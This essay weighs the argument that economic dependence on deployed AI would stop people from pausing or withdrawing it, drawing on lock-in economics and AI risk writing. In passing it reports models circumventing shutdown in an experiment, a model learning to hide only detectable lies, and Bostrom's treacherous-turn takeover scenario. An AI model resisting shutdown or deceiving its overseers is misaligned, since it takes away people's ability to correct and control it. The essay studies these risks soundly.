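# Economic Dependence on Deployed AI as an Obstacle to Pausing

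## The argument and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety worry that some later system, far more capable than today's, could do harm too great to repair. The entrenchment argument is a reason to doubt the common answer that people would see trouble coming and stop. Entrenchment is the process by which using a technology makes it harder to do without. People already pay for AI and arrange their work around it. If AI improves gradually, then by the time trouble shows, firms, governments and infrastructure may rely on it so heavily that the people in charge are unwilling to accept the consequences of stopping.

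Much of the underlying worry concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers and users intend. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their day (frontier models), reward good behaviour in training rather than writing out a model's behaviour line by line. They hope that the good behaviour carries over to situations they never tested, but it may not. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a system that its trainers penalise for lying. The system may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect, which is a nuisance in a weak system but could be a catastrophe in one that plans better than its overseers do.

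### Gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group, compares two definitions of a slow takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes on his book. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would be an economic upheaval.

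The two tests can give different answers about the same world. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a future in which AI improves steadily but has no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. In that future, the technology develops slowly but its economic effects arrive quickly. The difference matters here because AI becomes entrenched only through use. Thirty years of laboratory progress would be slow by Bostrom's test, but would leave nobody dependent on AI if it stayed in the laboratory. A slow takeoff by Christiano's test more or less implies dependence, since AI can hardly double world output if nobody uses it.

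The entrenchment argument concerns gradual takeoff in a sense that borrows from both men: AI moves from roughly human-level to far beyond it over years, with useful weaker systems in wide use along the way. (If it took only a few years, Bostrom would have filed it under "moderate".)

Many people expect this to be the safer path because it offers practice and warning. Carlsmith notes that weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where somebody will catch them, since it takes some strategic sense to foresee getting caught. He calls such episodes warning shots. The broader term "warning sign" covers any observed event or test result showing that deployed or soon-to-be-deployed AI may be dangerous. An early sign leaves researchers time to work out what it means. Carlsmith quotes Ben Garfinkel, who reasoned in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real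 problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and then "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead". The entrenchment argument gives reasons to doubt that people would stop after noticing the problem.

### Five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers sell useful AI systems well before anyone builds dangerous ones.
2. The capabilities that make AI valuable are the same capabilities that make it dangerous.
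3. Wide use raises the exit cost.
4. Warning signs come after the exit cost is already high.
5. The people who decide, facing that cost, do not stop.

The conclusion is that gradual takeoff provides extra time and nobody uses it to pause.

Exit cost is everything people lose or spend when they stop using a technology, minus what they recover by switching to a substitute. A hospital that loses the model it uses to draft discharge letters also loses staff hours and pays for retraining, but it recovers most of that loss if a rival model can take over within days. The exit cost of one model can therefore be small even when the exit cost of AI as a whole is enormous, so it matters a lot whether a warning sign raises doubts about one model or about AI as a whole.

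The argument depends on the claim that AI's value and danger share a source. If developers could remove the dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones, customers would lose little, and heavy dependence on AI would not be an obstacle to making it safe.

A small piece of arithmetic shows what a rising exit cost does to a warning. Let E be the exit cost, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and p the probability of that harm in the decider's own estimation. Someone who simply weighs the two sides stops when

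p × H > E, or equivalently p > E / H.

If H is a trillion dollars, for illustration, and E is one billion, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to justify stopping. Once E has grown to a hundred billion, the required chance is one in ten, a hundred times higher, so evidence that was just sufficient earlier no longer is.

The same inequality also shows a weakness in the argument. If H is human extinction, it is far larger than almost any E, so a decider who counted all of H would stop on little evidence, however dependent the economy had become. The argument therefore needs another reason why deciders would carry on. They might not believe the warning, or they might bear the exit cost themselves while most of the harm would fall on others. Carlsmith expects both, with some actors estimating the risk as lower and some accepting more risk for profit, power or competitive advantage. He adds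 that once less cautious actors use a risky system, more cautious ones come under pressure to use it too.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Together, the premises imply that people do not stop after the warning. They do not rule out that people might stop earlier, while the exit cost is still low, or commit at that stage to stopping if a stated trigger occurs.

### Pausing, halting a release, withdrawing

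"Stopping AI" can mean several things, and the argument applies to some more than others. A developer might have three models. Hospitals and banks use model A every day. Model B has finished training and is being tested in the laboratory. Model C is halfway through training.

A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing more capable models while existing models keep running. The developer would pause training by shutting down C's training run for two months, or halt a release by keeping B in the laboratory past its planned launch date. Taking A away from the hospitals and banks would be a withdrawal, or rollback.

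Stopping C's training and withdrawing A affect different people. When C's training stops, the developer has idle chips and perhaps a shrinking lead, but no hospital loses a service it already uses. Only withdrawing A imposes the exit cost on existing users. Read strictly, then, the claim that wide use raises the exit cost is about withdrawal, and it takes a further argument to show that wide use is an obstacle to pausing. That argument could be that the developer has borrowed against the revenue from C, that customers have built their plans around it, or that a government is counting on the national lead. These claims may well be true, but they concern gains that people expect from the next model, and someone could doubt them while granting that nobody will ever switch off A.

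A pause also does nothing about a danger in a model already in use. If the warning sign concerns A, stopping C leaves the hazard unchanged.

### Who has made the argument

The general worry is older than modern AI. David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that a technology is easy to change while people know little about its effects and hard to change once they know more. For AI, an early version is a story in chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In the story, AI systems spread into trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. There are mishaps, including a driverless truck that crashes into oncoming traffic and a drone that fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgment by the AI. Some people call for regulation and others for smarter systems, and development continues. The smarter systems do have fewer accidents, so the public concludes that smarter AI is safer.

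When a research team later comes close to general machine intelligence, anyone who objects is in a weak position. Earlier alarmists were wrong, and the safety record has improved with every generation. Large industries have a stake in the technology, and many people regard it as key to economic competitiveness and military security. Researchers have worked toward the goal for most of a century, and the new system has passed its tests. The team releases it, and it makes what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. After cooperating while it was weak, it acts against people once it is strong enough to win.

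Bostrom's story is related to the five-premise argument but differs from it. In the story the warnings come early and people misread them, whereas in the entrenchment argument they come late. When Bostrom writes that "too much has been invested to pull back now", he means the effort and careers of the people building AI. Nobody in the story needs the drones to get by. The story illustrates how deciders might carry on, with vested interests as one reason among several, but it is little help in understanding exit cost. As a scenario, it also shows only that such a course of events is coherent, not that it is likely.

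Carlsmith comes nearer to the pull of useful systems. He asks the reader to imagine genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than humans, who will design vaccines and win elections for whoever gives them the right rewards. Scientists confine them at first. Then a pandemic starts, and the pressure to let the chimps help becomes very hard to resist, even for people who know that the animals might seize power if they got the chance. He expects something similar with AI, and he gives three reasons why warning shots may not be enough:

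- Recognising a problem is not solving it, and a fix may suppress the visible behaviour while leaving the cause in place.
- More capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will detect, so the warnings may thin out just as the danger grows.
- Some actors will go ahead in full knowledge of the problem.

He makes a comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began paying attention at high levels in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and the problem is still growing.

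But Carlsmith also gives some of the better evidence on the other side. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Societies have held back from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons, and companies can recall products quickly. He thinks a frightening enough failure could lead to bans that would seem impossible in calmer times, and that such corrections "could well be enough to avert catastrophe". His fears that they will fail rest more on technical difficulty, competition and the number of actors involved than on dependence.

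Economic dependence becomes central in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national security policy. It argues that whoever declines to let AI guide decisions falls behind rivals who do. At first the systems write emails and handle administrative tasks. Later they run complex projects, whole departments and supply chains too large for any human to manage. Once AI-run operations set the pace, a firm needs more AI to keep up. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the end state "irreversible entanglement", in which people can no longer separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and have lost the skills they would need to take over again. Similarly, an army that gave up its AI would be no match for one that kept it. This dependence builds up through small choices that each save some time or money, without anyone deciding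 on the outcome.

That is the fullest statement of how wide use might raise the exit cost, though it describes a mechanism without measuring it. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. The comparison is fair in that respect, but hardly anyone thinks the grid is out of control. Dependence traps people only if the thing they depend on is itself the hazard, so the argument depends largely on the claim that AI's value and its danger have the same source.

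Hendrycks and colleagues would expect a voluntary moratorium to fail even without economic dependence on AI. They write that militaries want the same hazardous capabilities that would trigger the moratorium, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. Rivalry is therefore a competing explanation for any failure to pause. Anyone who cites such a failure as a sign of entrenchment has to show that dependence, rather than fear of a competitor, kept the programme going.

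### Unwilling and unable

Two recent analyses of how people might lose control of AI treat dependence as a reason that operators fail to step in. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from safety-critical engineering, in which the analyst models a controller who watches a process and sends it commands, then looks for ways a necessary command might never come. In one scenario, the human controllers recognise that they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to. The reason may be economic (the firm's revenue depends on the system), operational (a critical service would go down), political (powerful investors resist) or psychological (the people in charge have staked their reputations on the project and are slow to admit a problem).

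Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a different condition, in which an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, but find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The important question, in their view, is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, which a nominal right to withdraw does not settle.

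A bank that keeps a faulty model because replacing it would use up a year's profit is unwilling to stop using it. A hospital that has let go of everyone who knew the manual procedure, and has no second supplier, cannot stop this week without abandoning patients. It probably could with a year's notice, at some expense, so whether an organization is unable to stop or only unwilling depends partly on how much time it has. Hendrycks and his co-authors use "irreversible entanglement" for both conditions, sometimes describing a cost that keeps growing and sometimes a separation that people can no longer carry out.

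The remedies differ too. Changing who bears the cost, or who has the power to decide, might change the bank's decision but would not help the hospital. The hospital needs what Sienicki and Sienicki recommend: independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and a tested changeover procedure. An AI process can also be hard to stop for purely technical reasons, when it runs across many machines and organisations and switching off one part leaves the others running. That can happen with a system nobody depends on, so it belongs to a separate argument.

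Both analyses describe how control could fail, but neither includes data on how often operators have recognized a danger and left the system running. They therefore support dependence as a plausible cause of inaction, but don't establish how common it is.

### What evidence can settle

All five premises are empirical, but some are much easier to test than others. The market clearly shows that developers sell useful systems early, though it is still an open question at what point a system becomes "dangerous". Researchers can test whether value and danger share a source by trying to remove a hazardous ability and measuring how much useful work is lost with it. Outages, price changes and actual withdrawals give some idea of exit costs. There is also a record of how deciders have behaved, both with AI and with older technologies that people came to rely on before they understood the harm.

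The timing claim is the hardest to assess because it compares how fast dependence grows with when warning signs arrive. Observers can roughly track dependence as it grows, but nobody can predict when the signs will come. A sign that looks late today might turn out to have been early if dangerous systems are still many years off.

Evidence will not settle how much risk a given benefit justifies. Someone could accept every premise of the argument, expect people to keep their AI systems running despite repeated warnings, and still think that was the right choice.

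## Technological lock-in and path dependence

Economists and historians have studied for decades how wide use makes a technology hard to give up. Their cases are mostly typewriters, cars and power stations, but the mechanisms are general enough to check against AI. Path dependence means that earlier choices, including accidental ones, limit which choices are practical later. Lock-in means that users stay with a technology because any one of them would lose more than they gained by leaving.

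Path dependence can exist without lock-in. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls eventually stabilises, but it can do so at almost any level, depending mostly on the first few draws, and both colours remain in the urn. Lock-in requires stronger feedback, which makes a small lead grow until one option takes over completely.

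### Why a technology becomes hard to leave

The best-known case is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes spent six years improving his machine and rearranged its letters so that the typebars would jam less often, as David recounts in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, QWERTY had no great head start, with not many more than 5,000 machines in the United States, and rival designs were appearing that had no typebars to jam. One rival layout had a home row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Even so, by the mid-1890s the American industry was settling on QWERTY.

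David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, which made offices more likely to buy it. This is a network effect, in which each user gains when others choose the same thing. Expectations strengthen the effect, since anyone who thinks one layout will win has a reason to choose it now.

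Typists' skills then made the choice of QWERTY hard to undo. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was cheap and getting cheaper, so makers of rival typewriters offered QWERTY to suit the typists who already knew it.

Economies of scale come from costs that a producer pays once, however many customers it has, and these costs are very large in frontier AI. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite research in which the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. A developer with millions of users can spread that cost across them and charge less than a small rival could. Customers stay for the low price. The training cost is not itself a reason to continue, because continuing does not recover the money.

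Technologies also improve with use, because makers and users find faults and fix them, a process economists call learning by using. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once real designs had spent time in the air. He suspects that petrol cars beat steam cars partly in this way. Petrol took a small lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars, and large manufacturers then put their efforts into petrol. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that engineers could design a steam car engine that weighed about the same as a petrol engine, with fuel costs no higher. A safer kind of AI that few people had used would likewise look worse than the established kind, partly because nobody had spent years improving it.

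Complementary investments are the things other people build because a technology exists. The car needed petroleum, glass and rubber industries, then roads, service stations and motels, and each of these became more valuable as the number of cars grew. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) adds that financing also tends to favor established technologies. American companies paid for nearly 90 percent of their investment between 1952 and 1995 out of their own earnings, so the profits of an established technology mostly went back into it. Complementary investments may also have to be compatible with each other. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, a new railway line nearly always copied the track gauge of the lines it joined, even when its engineers preferred another.

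Finally, governments write rules around a technology, and the rules outlast the reasons for them. Governments license drivers, set safety standards, and promise electricity companies a return on their power plants. The industries that benefit then lobby for more. Unruh lists the Portland Cement Association and the National Paving Brick Association among the groups that pressed the US government to build roads. He notes that formal institutions of this kind take decades to change, and that customs can take centuries.

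### Arthur's model in numbers

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled the process as two technologies, A and B, competing for users who arrive one at a time. R-users prefer A and S-users prefer B, but both get more from a technology the more adopters it already has.

Let a and b be the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B. An R-user gets 10 + a from A and 8 + b from B. An S-user gets 8 + a from A and 10 + b from B. An S-user will therefore choose A, against natural preference, once

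8 + a > 10 + b, or equivalently a − b > 2.

| Earlier adopters | R-user: A / B | S-user: A / B | What the next user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 10 / 8 | 8 / 10 | R picks A, S picks B |
| a = 3, b = 0 | 13 / 8 | 11 / 10 | both pick A |
| a = 20, b = 0 | 30 / 8 | 28 / 10 | both pick A |

After three R-users in a row choose A, every later arrival does too, which increases A's lead and gives the next user a stronger reason to choose it. Had three S-users come first, B would have won in the same way. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical note, treats the lead as a random walk that stops for good at a barrier on either side, which with these numbers is a lead of three. If both kinds of user are equally likely to arrive, and a user who values the technologies equally tosses a coin, A starts with a 50 percent chance of winning. If the first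 arrival is an R-user, that chance rises to five in seven, or about 71 percent.

The example also shows why it is cheaper to intervene early. Before anyone has adopted either technology, a government that wanted B to win could persuade even R-users to choose it by paying each adopter slightly more than 2. Once twenty people have adopted A, the payment has to exceed 18 to attract an S-user and 22 to attract an R-user. Arthur concludes that small taxes and subsidies stop working after lock-in, but that a large enough subsidy may drive out the dominant technology.

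In Arthur's original model, each adopter keeps the chosen technology for good, and later arrivals do not change its value to that person. The model therefore explains why newcomers adopt the leading technology, but it needs a small change to cover exit. Suppose that a and b count the other people now using each technology, and that anyone may switch. Three R-users arrive first and eighteen S-users follow, so all twenty-one are on A. Each S-user has twenty fellow users and gets 28, but would get only 10 by moving to B alone. If everyone moved together, each S-user would get 30. The R-users would drop from 30 to 28, so the whole group would gain 18 × 2 − 3 × 2 = 30. But an S-user who moved first would lose 18, so nobody wants to go first.

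Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no one can do better by changing course alone. It can be stable even though a coordinated move would benefit most of the people involved. Getting users to move together would solve the problem in this example, but it would not help if B did not exist.

Arthur's model also leaves out danger. His adopters know exactly what each technology offers them when they choose, and at worst they end up with the less useful of two tools. Collingridge's dilemma, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), concerns harms that come to light only after a technology has become hard to change. The mechanisms that David and Arthur describe explain why change gets harder, but they give no reason to think that harms are discovered late, which is a separate claim about the technology in question.

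### Whole systems and the politics around them

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, called the combined effect of these mechanisms "momentum". In a 1983 passage that Unruh quotes, Hughes describes how it built up in electric power. First, manufacturers invested in factories and machinery. Colleges then taught the new technology, research institutes worked on its problems, and a growing number of engineers, skilled workers and managers committed their experience to it. Each group had its own reason to want the system to grow, and none had to consider whether growth would make it harder to stop.

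Unruh applies the idea to fossil fuels, arguing that industrial economies are in "carbon lock-in", where markets and policy both hold back cleaner alternatives even when these would save money. He analyzes what he calls a techno-institutional complex, meaning a technology together with the companies, agencies, professions and habits that have grown up around it. To show that people pass up savings, he cites a British government study from 1980 that found cost-effective ways to cut the energy used per unit of output by a fifth. After those savings had been made, a 1990 study found similar ways to save another fifth.

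Many economists would reply that the savings must have had hidden costs, or companies would have taken them. Unruh reports this view and admits that systematic research has not settled the matter. He argues from cases, without a formal model, so his account is better at showing how the parts of a system support each other than at measuring how strongly.

Carbon is a fairly good example of Collingridge's dilemma. Scientists had the basic theory in the nineteenth century, as Carlsmith's chronology shows, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not announce until 1995 that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on the global climate". By then the cars, power stations and suburbs were in place. Seto, Davis and colleagues write in *Carbon Lock-In* that large capital costs and long infrastructure lifetimes make carbon especially prone to entrenchment. Unruh does not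 regard carbon lock-in as permanent, but suggests in a follow-up article (2002) that breaking it may take a force from outside the system.

Removing AI from public services would be a political decision, and Pierson thinks established arrangements are harder to reverse in politics than in markets. Citizens who dislike their pension rules cannot switch to a competitor's, as dissatisfied customers can. Politicians have short time horizons, and most political institutions make it easier to keep a rule than to change it. Results are also hard to trace to their causes, so people may misunderstand a policy for years. Meanwhile they train for the jobs and form the organisations that existing policy rewards, which makes the policy harder to change.

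### How often people really get stuck

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reject much of this. They doubt that QWERTY is inferior and think costly lock-in is rare.

David supports his case for the rival Dvorak keyboard with typing records, an Apple advertisement that promised a gain of 20 to 40 percent, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. The records were set by unusual typists, and the advertisement is a biased source. David explains that employers had little reason to retrain their staff, because a typist could take the new skill to another company. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would come out ahead even if the typist left after a month. The risk of losing typists is therefore a strained explanation for why every employer held back for decades. A more natural one is that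 the benefit was smaller than the Navy reported. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, also defends the layout, finding that QWERTY and its foreign variants met their users' needs and solved their technical problems highly efficiently.

Liebowitz and Margolis, as Pierson summarises them, argue more broadly that there is nothing to correct if people chose as well as they could with the information they had and no worthwhile switch is available now. The cases that matter are those in which people could do better by switching, and these should be uncommon because somebody could make money by arranging the switch. In the worked example, a company that held the patent on B could pay the first S-users to move and recover the money from later ones. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) objects on related grounds to theories that give luck a large role, arguing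 that living standards could hardly have risen for so long, with so few interruptions, if technologies won purely by chance. It concedes that most advocates of path dependence do not go that far.

Pierson thinks the argument has considerable merit when applied to companies' investment choices. But he replies that many of the gains from a better path go to people outside the company that pays for it, so no investor can collect them. For instance, nobody can patent a well-designed legal system. He also thinks a path can be worth explaining even if nobody could have improved on it.

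Benefits to non-customers matter most when a technology is dangerous. A company can profit from moving people to a better keyboard because the users themselves benefit and will pay. When the reason to switch is that a technology endangers everyone else, most of the people who benefit are not customers, and the company cannot charge them. The market remedy would work for AI if the safer model were also the better product, but then people would need little persuading to switch.

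The dispute over QWERTY's quality also matters less here than it does in economics. Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that it is an excellent keyboard, retraining everyone who uses it would still be expensive. The entrenchment argument depends only on that expense, not on the technology having been a poor commercial choice.

### One model or all of AI

Most of the classic cases involve product lock-in, in which people stay with one product rather than switch to a rival that does the same job. A typist who gives up QWERTY, for example, can use another keyboard layout. Category lock-in is dependence on a whole kind of technology, so giving it up means doing without or going back to what came before.

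The history of electricity shows that dependence on a technology can grow even as an early version of it is replaced. Thomas Edison opened a direct-current system in New York in 1882, but direct current could not travel even two kilometres. Alternating current could go much further. After an intense contest between 1887 and 1892, it became the standard, and it eventually absorbed direct-current networks like Edison's. Dependence on electricity grew faster because the better version won.

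Product lock-in for AI looks fairly weak at the technical level. An application usually sends requests to a provider's server, and rival providers offer similar interfaces, so a programmer can often switch providers by changing a few lines of code. Network effects are also modest, since someone drafting a letter gains little from strangers using the same model.

The arrangements around the model are harder to transfer to a new one. Staff learn which mistakes a model tends to make and design their checks to catch them, and a replacement will make different mistakes. Where a regulator or internal auditor has approved a system built on one model, a new model may need separate approval. The government removal orders of 2026 are a better guide to the size of these switching costs than any analogy. In principle, though, the costs end once the new model is working.

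Giving up AI altogether differs from switching developers because the only substitute is the old way of working, which needs staff who can still do the task unaided. David's typists had learned one skill and were reluctant to learn another, whereas people who use AI may lose a skill they once had, and eventually there may be nobody left to teach it. Complementary investment also ties companies to AI in general rather than to one developer. A data centre can run any developer's models, but its owner will lose a great deal of money if demand for AI collapses.

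Economic dependence on AI is much closer to Unruh's carbon lock-in than to David's QWERTY keyboard. Schön and colleagues likewise trace the systemic environmental risks of AI mainly to its integration into social, economic and physical infrastructure, and name path dependence as one way those risks grow. But power stations last for decades, while AI chips become outdated within years, so there are more frequent chances to stop. Many of the people who did AI's current tasks by hand are also still working. Both facts suggest that AI is easier to give up now than fossil fuels are, although the second advantage will shrink each year that those people's skills go unused.

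Some early choices about AI are already impossible to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) points to the choice between publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it, and offering access only through the developer's own servers. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, even if a warning sign appears the following week and every paying customer is willing to stop.

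Jedlička also criticises accounts of gradual AI risk in which every feedback pushes the same way. He expects workers and companies whose income depends on AI to form a bloc that defends it, but he also expects people who lose jobs or autonomy to organise against it. Lock-in research covers these opponents less, because it mostly studies what people gain by adopting a technology. Its models are therefore likely to overstate how secure a technology is when wide use creates many opponents as well as customers.

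Weak product lock-in also makes it less risky for a developer to pause alone. In a market like the one Arthur describes, where a small lead becomes permanent, a developer that paused alone would have good reason to fear losing its customers to a rival, and only a pause that covered both companies would avoid the problem. But if customers can change models in an afternoon, they can also change back, so a developer that stopped for two months could hope to recover much of what it lost.

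## Whether AI's value and its danger come from the same capabilities

The entrenchment argument holds only if AI's usefulness and its danger come from the same capabilities. Otherwise, developers could remove the danger with little loss to their customers. How much useful work customers would lose depends on which capability developers remove.

How much useful work goes out with the danger depends on the ability in question.

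### What customers buy and what evaluators fear

The overlap between AI's value and its danger is easiest to see in coding. Repairing a program's security flaws and exploiting them both require finding them first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the same progress can strengthen defences and enable attacks. Within weeks, the company had an example from testing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model also found and used two zero-days, flaws the software's makers do not yet know about. OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers, whereas a criminal would have kept them secret.

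Defenders and attackers do the same work until they find a flaw. Then a defender writes a repair, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. A model could in principle be good at one and poor at the other, but security teams also write exploits to show that a flaw is real and should be fixed before others.

Coding ability also speeds up AI research, and some safety researchers fear this more than hacking. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. She expects this loop to produce systems able to overpower human civilization. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, looking for signs of such a loop. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a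 la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Developers value the same ability highly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but the median researcher was also using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Faster AI research is both what these users want and what Cotra fears, so a developer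 cannot remove the danger without losing the benefit.

The ability to work autonomously for long periods is harder to separate from danger than any specialised skill. Customers pay for an agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, because it frees their staff to do something else. The longer it runs unwatched, the more labour it saves and the further a mistake or an attack can go before anyone checks. This independence is part of OpenAI's definition of its highest danger level, Critical. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. Customers also want an office assistant to be able to plan and carry out work from a high-level goal.

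Planning is similar, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is not very useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models circumvented the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. A shutdown is an obstacle to finishing the list, so this may be ordinary persistence, misapplied. It was also fairly easy to correct. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in OpenAI's o3, although xAI's Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Models can therefore be persistent without resisting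 shutdown, at least when little is at stake, and Thorstad points out that no model in the experiment was about to cause serious harm.

The valuable and dangerous capabilities overlap even more closely in persuasion. A company pays for advertising copy or a sales assistant because it changes what people do. Manipulation takes much the same skill, and whether a message is manipulative depends on whether it is true and whose interests it serves. A developer can forbid a model from lying about a product, but a sales department would have no use for a model that could not persuade anyone.

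Useful and dangerous scientific knowledge overlap heavily in general subjects but only slightly in some specialised ones. Anyone designing a vaccine needs to understand how viruses infect cells. Very few paying customers need instructions for making a particular virus spread more easily, and a developer could vet the laboratories that do. Such specialised knowledge is the best candidate for removal, and the hazard is serious. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI rated its November 2026 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for biological and chemical capabilities, the level below Critical.

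### Capability, revenue and danger over time

If value and danger share a source, measures of the two should rise together as models improve. The best-known measure of general capability is METR's time horizon, explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has human experts attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human needs:

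P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human twelve hours, and the model itself usually works for much less time than that.

The table compares these horizons, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with Anthropic's revenue and OpenAI's cybersecurity designations. The revenue figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 initial public offering. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives the total for 2025 and the first half of 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the second and third quarters. Run-rate revenue is an annualized figure, calculated here by multiplying each quarter's revenue by four. The 2026 figures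 are interim results, which companies normally publish unaudited.

| Period | 50% time horizon | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's highest cyber designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November): about 4.9 hours | $4.6 billion (full year) | Below High |
| January–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February): about 12 hours | $18.9 billion (run rate) | High (February) |
| April–June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (added in May): no reliable figure | $46.2 billion (run rate) | High |
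| July–September 2026 | No new measurement | $67.8 billion (run rate) | Critical (GPT-6 Astra, 1 September) |

The fact that all three rose together does not prove a common cause, since almost anything that grew during the AI boom would show the same pattern. Heavier spending on computing could have improved coding and hacking separately, and Anthropic could have gained customers for reasons unrelated to longer horizons. The revenue and the danger designations also come from different companies, and OpenAI decides for itself when one of its models meets the threshold for a designation.

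The capability series is also uncertain at its high end. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and even the twelve-hour figure for Opus 4.6 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and often relies on guesses about how long they would take humans. Equal multiples in task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

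Value and danger may also depend on different success rates. A company that cannot check every piece of work needs high reliability, while an attacker who loses little by failing can manage with less. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 percent horizon rose from about 49 minutes to 70, a change well within the margin of error. Repeated attempts help only to a point. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so trying again could change the result only for the rest.

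AI seems to do worse on real work than on the benchmark. For Opus 4.6, the two published horizons imply a b of about 0.6, which gives roughly a 70 percent chance of success on a three-hour task. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. These were different models doing different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the same conclusion from data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and thinks the gap is widening. If so, customers' ability to hand over whole jobs has grown more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

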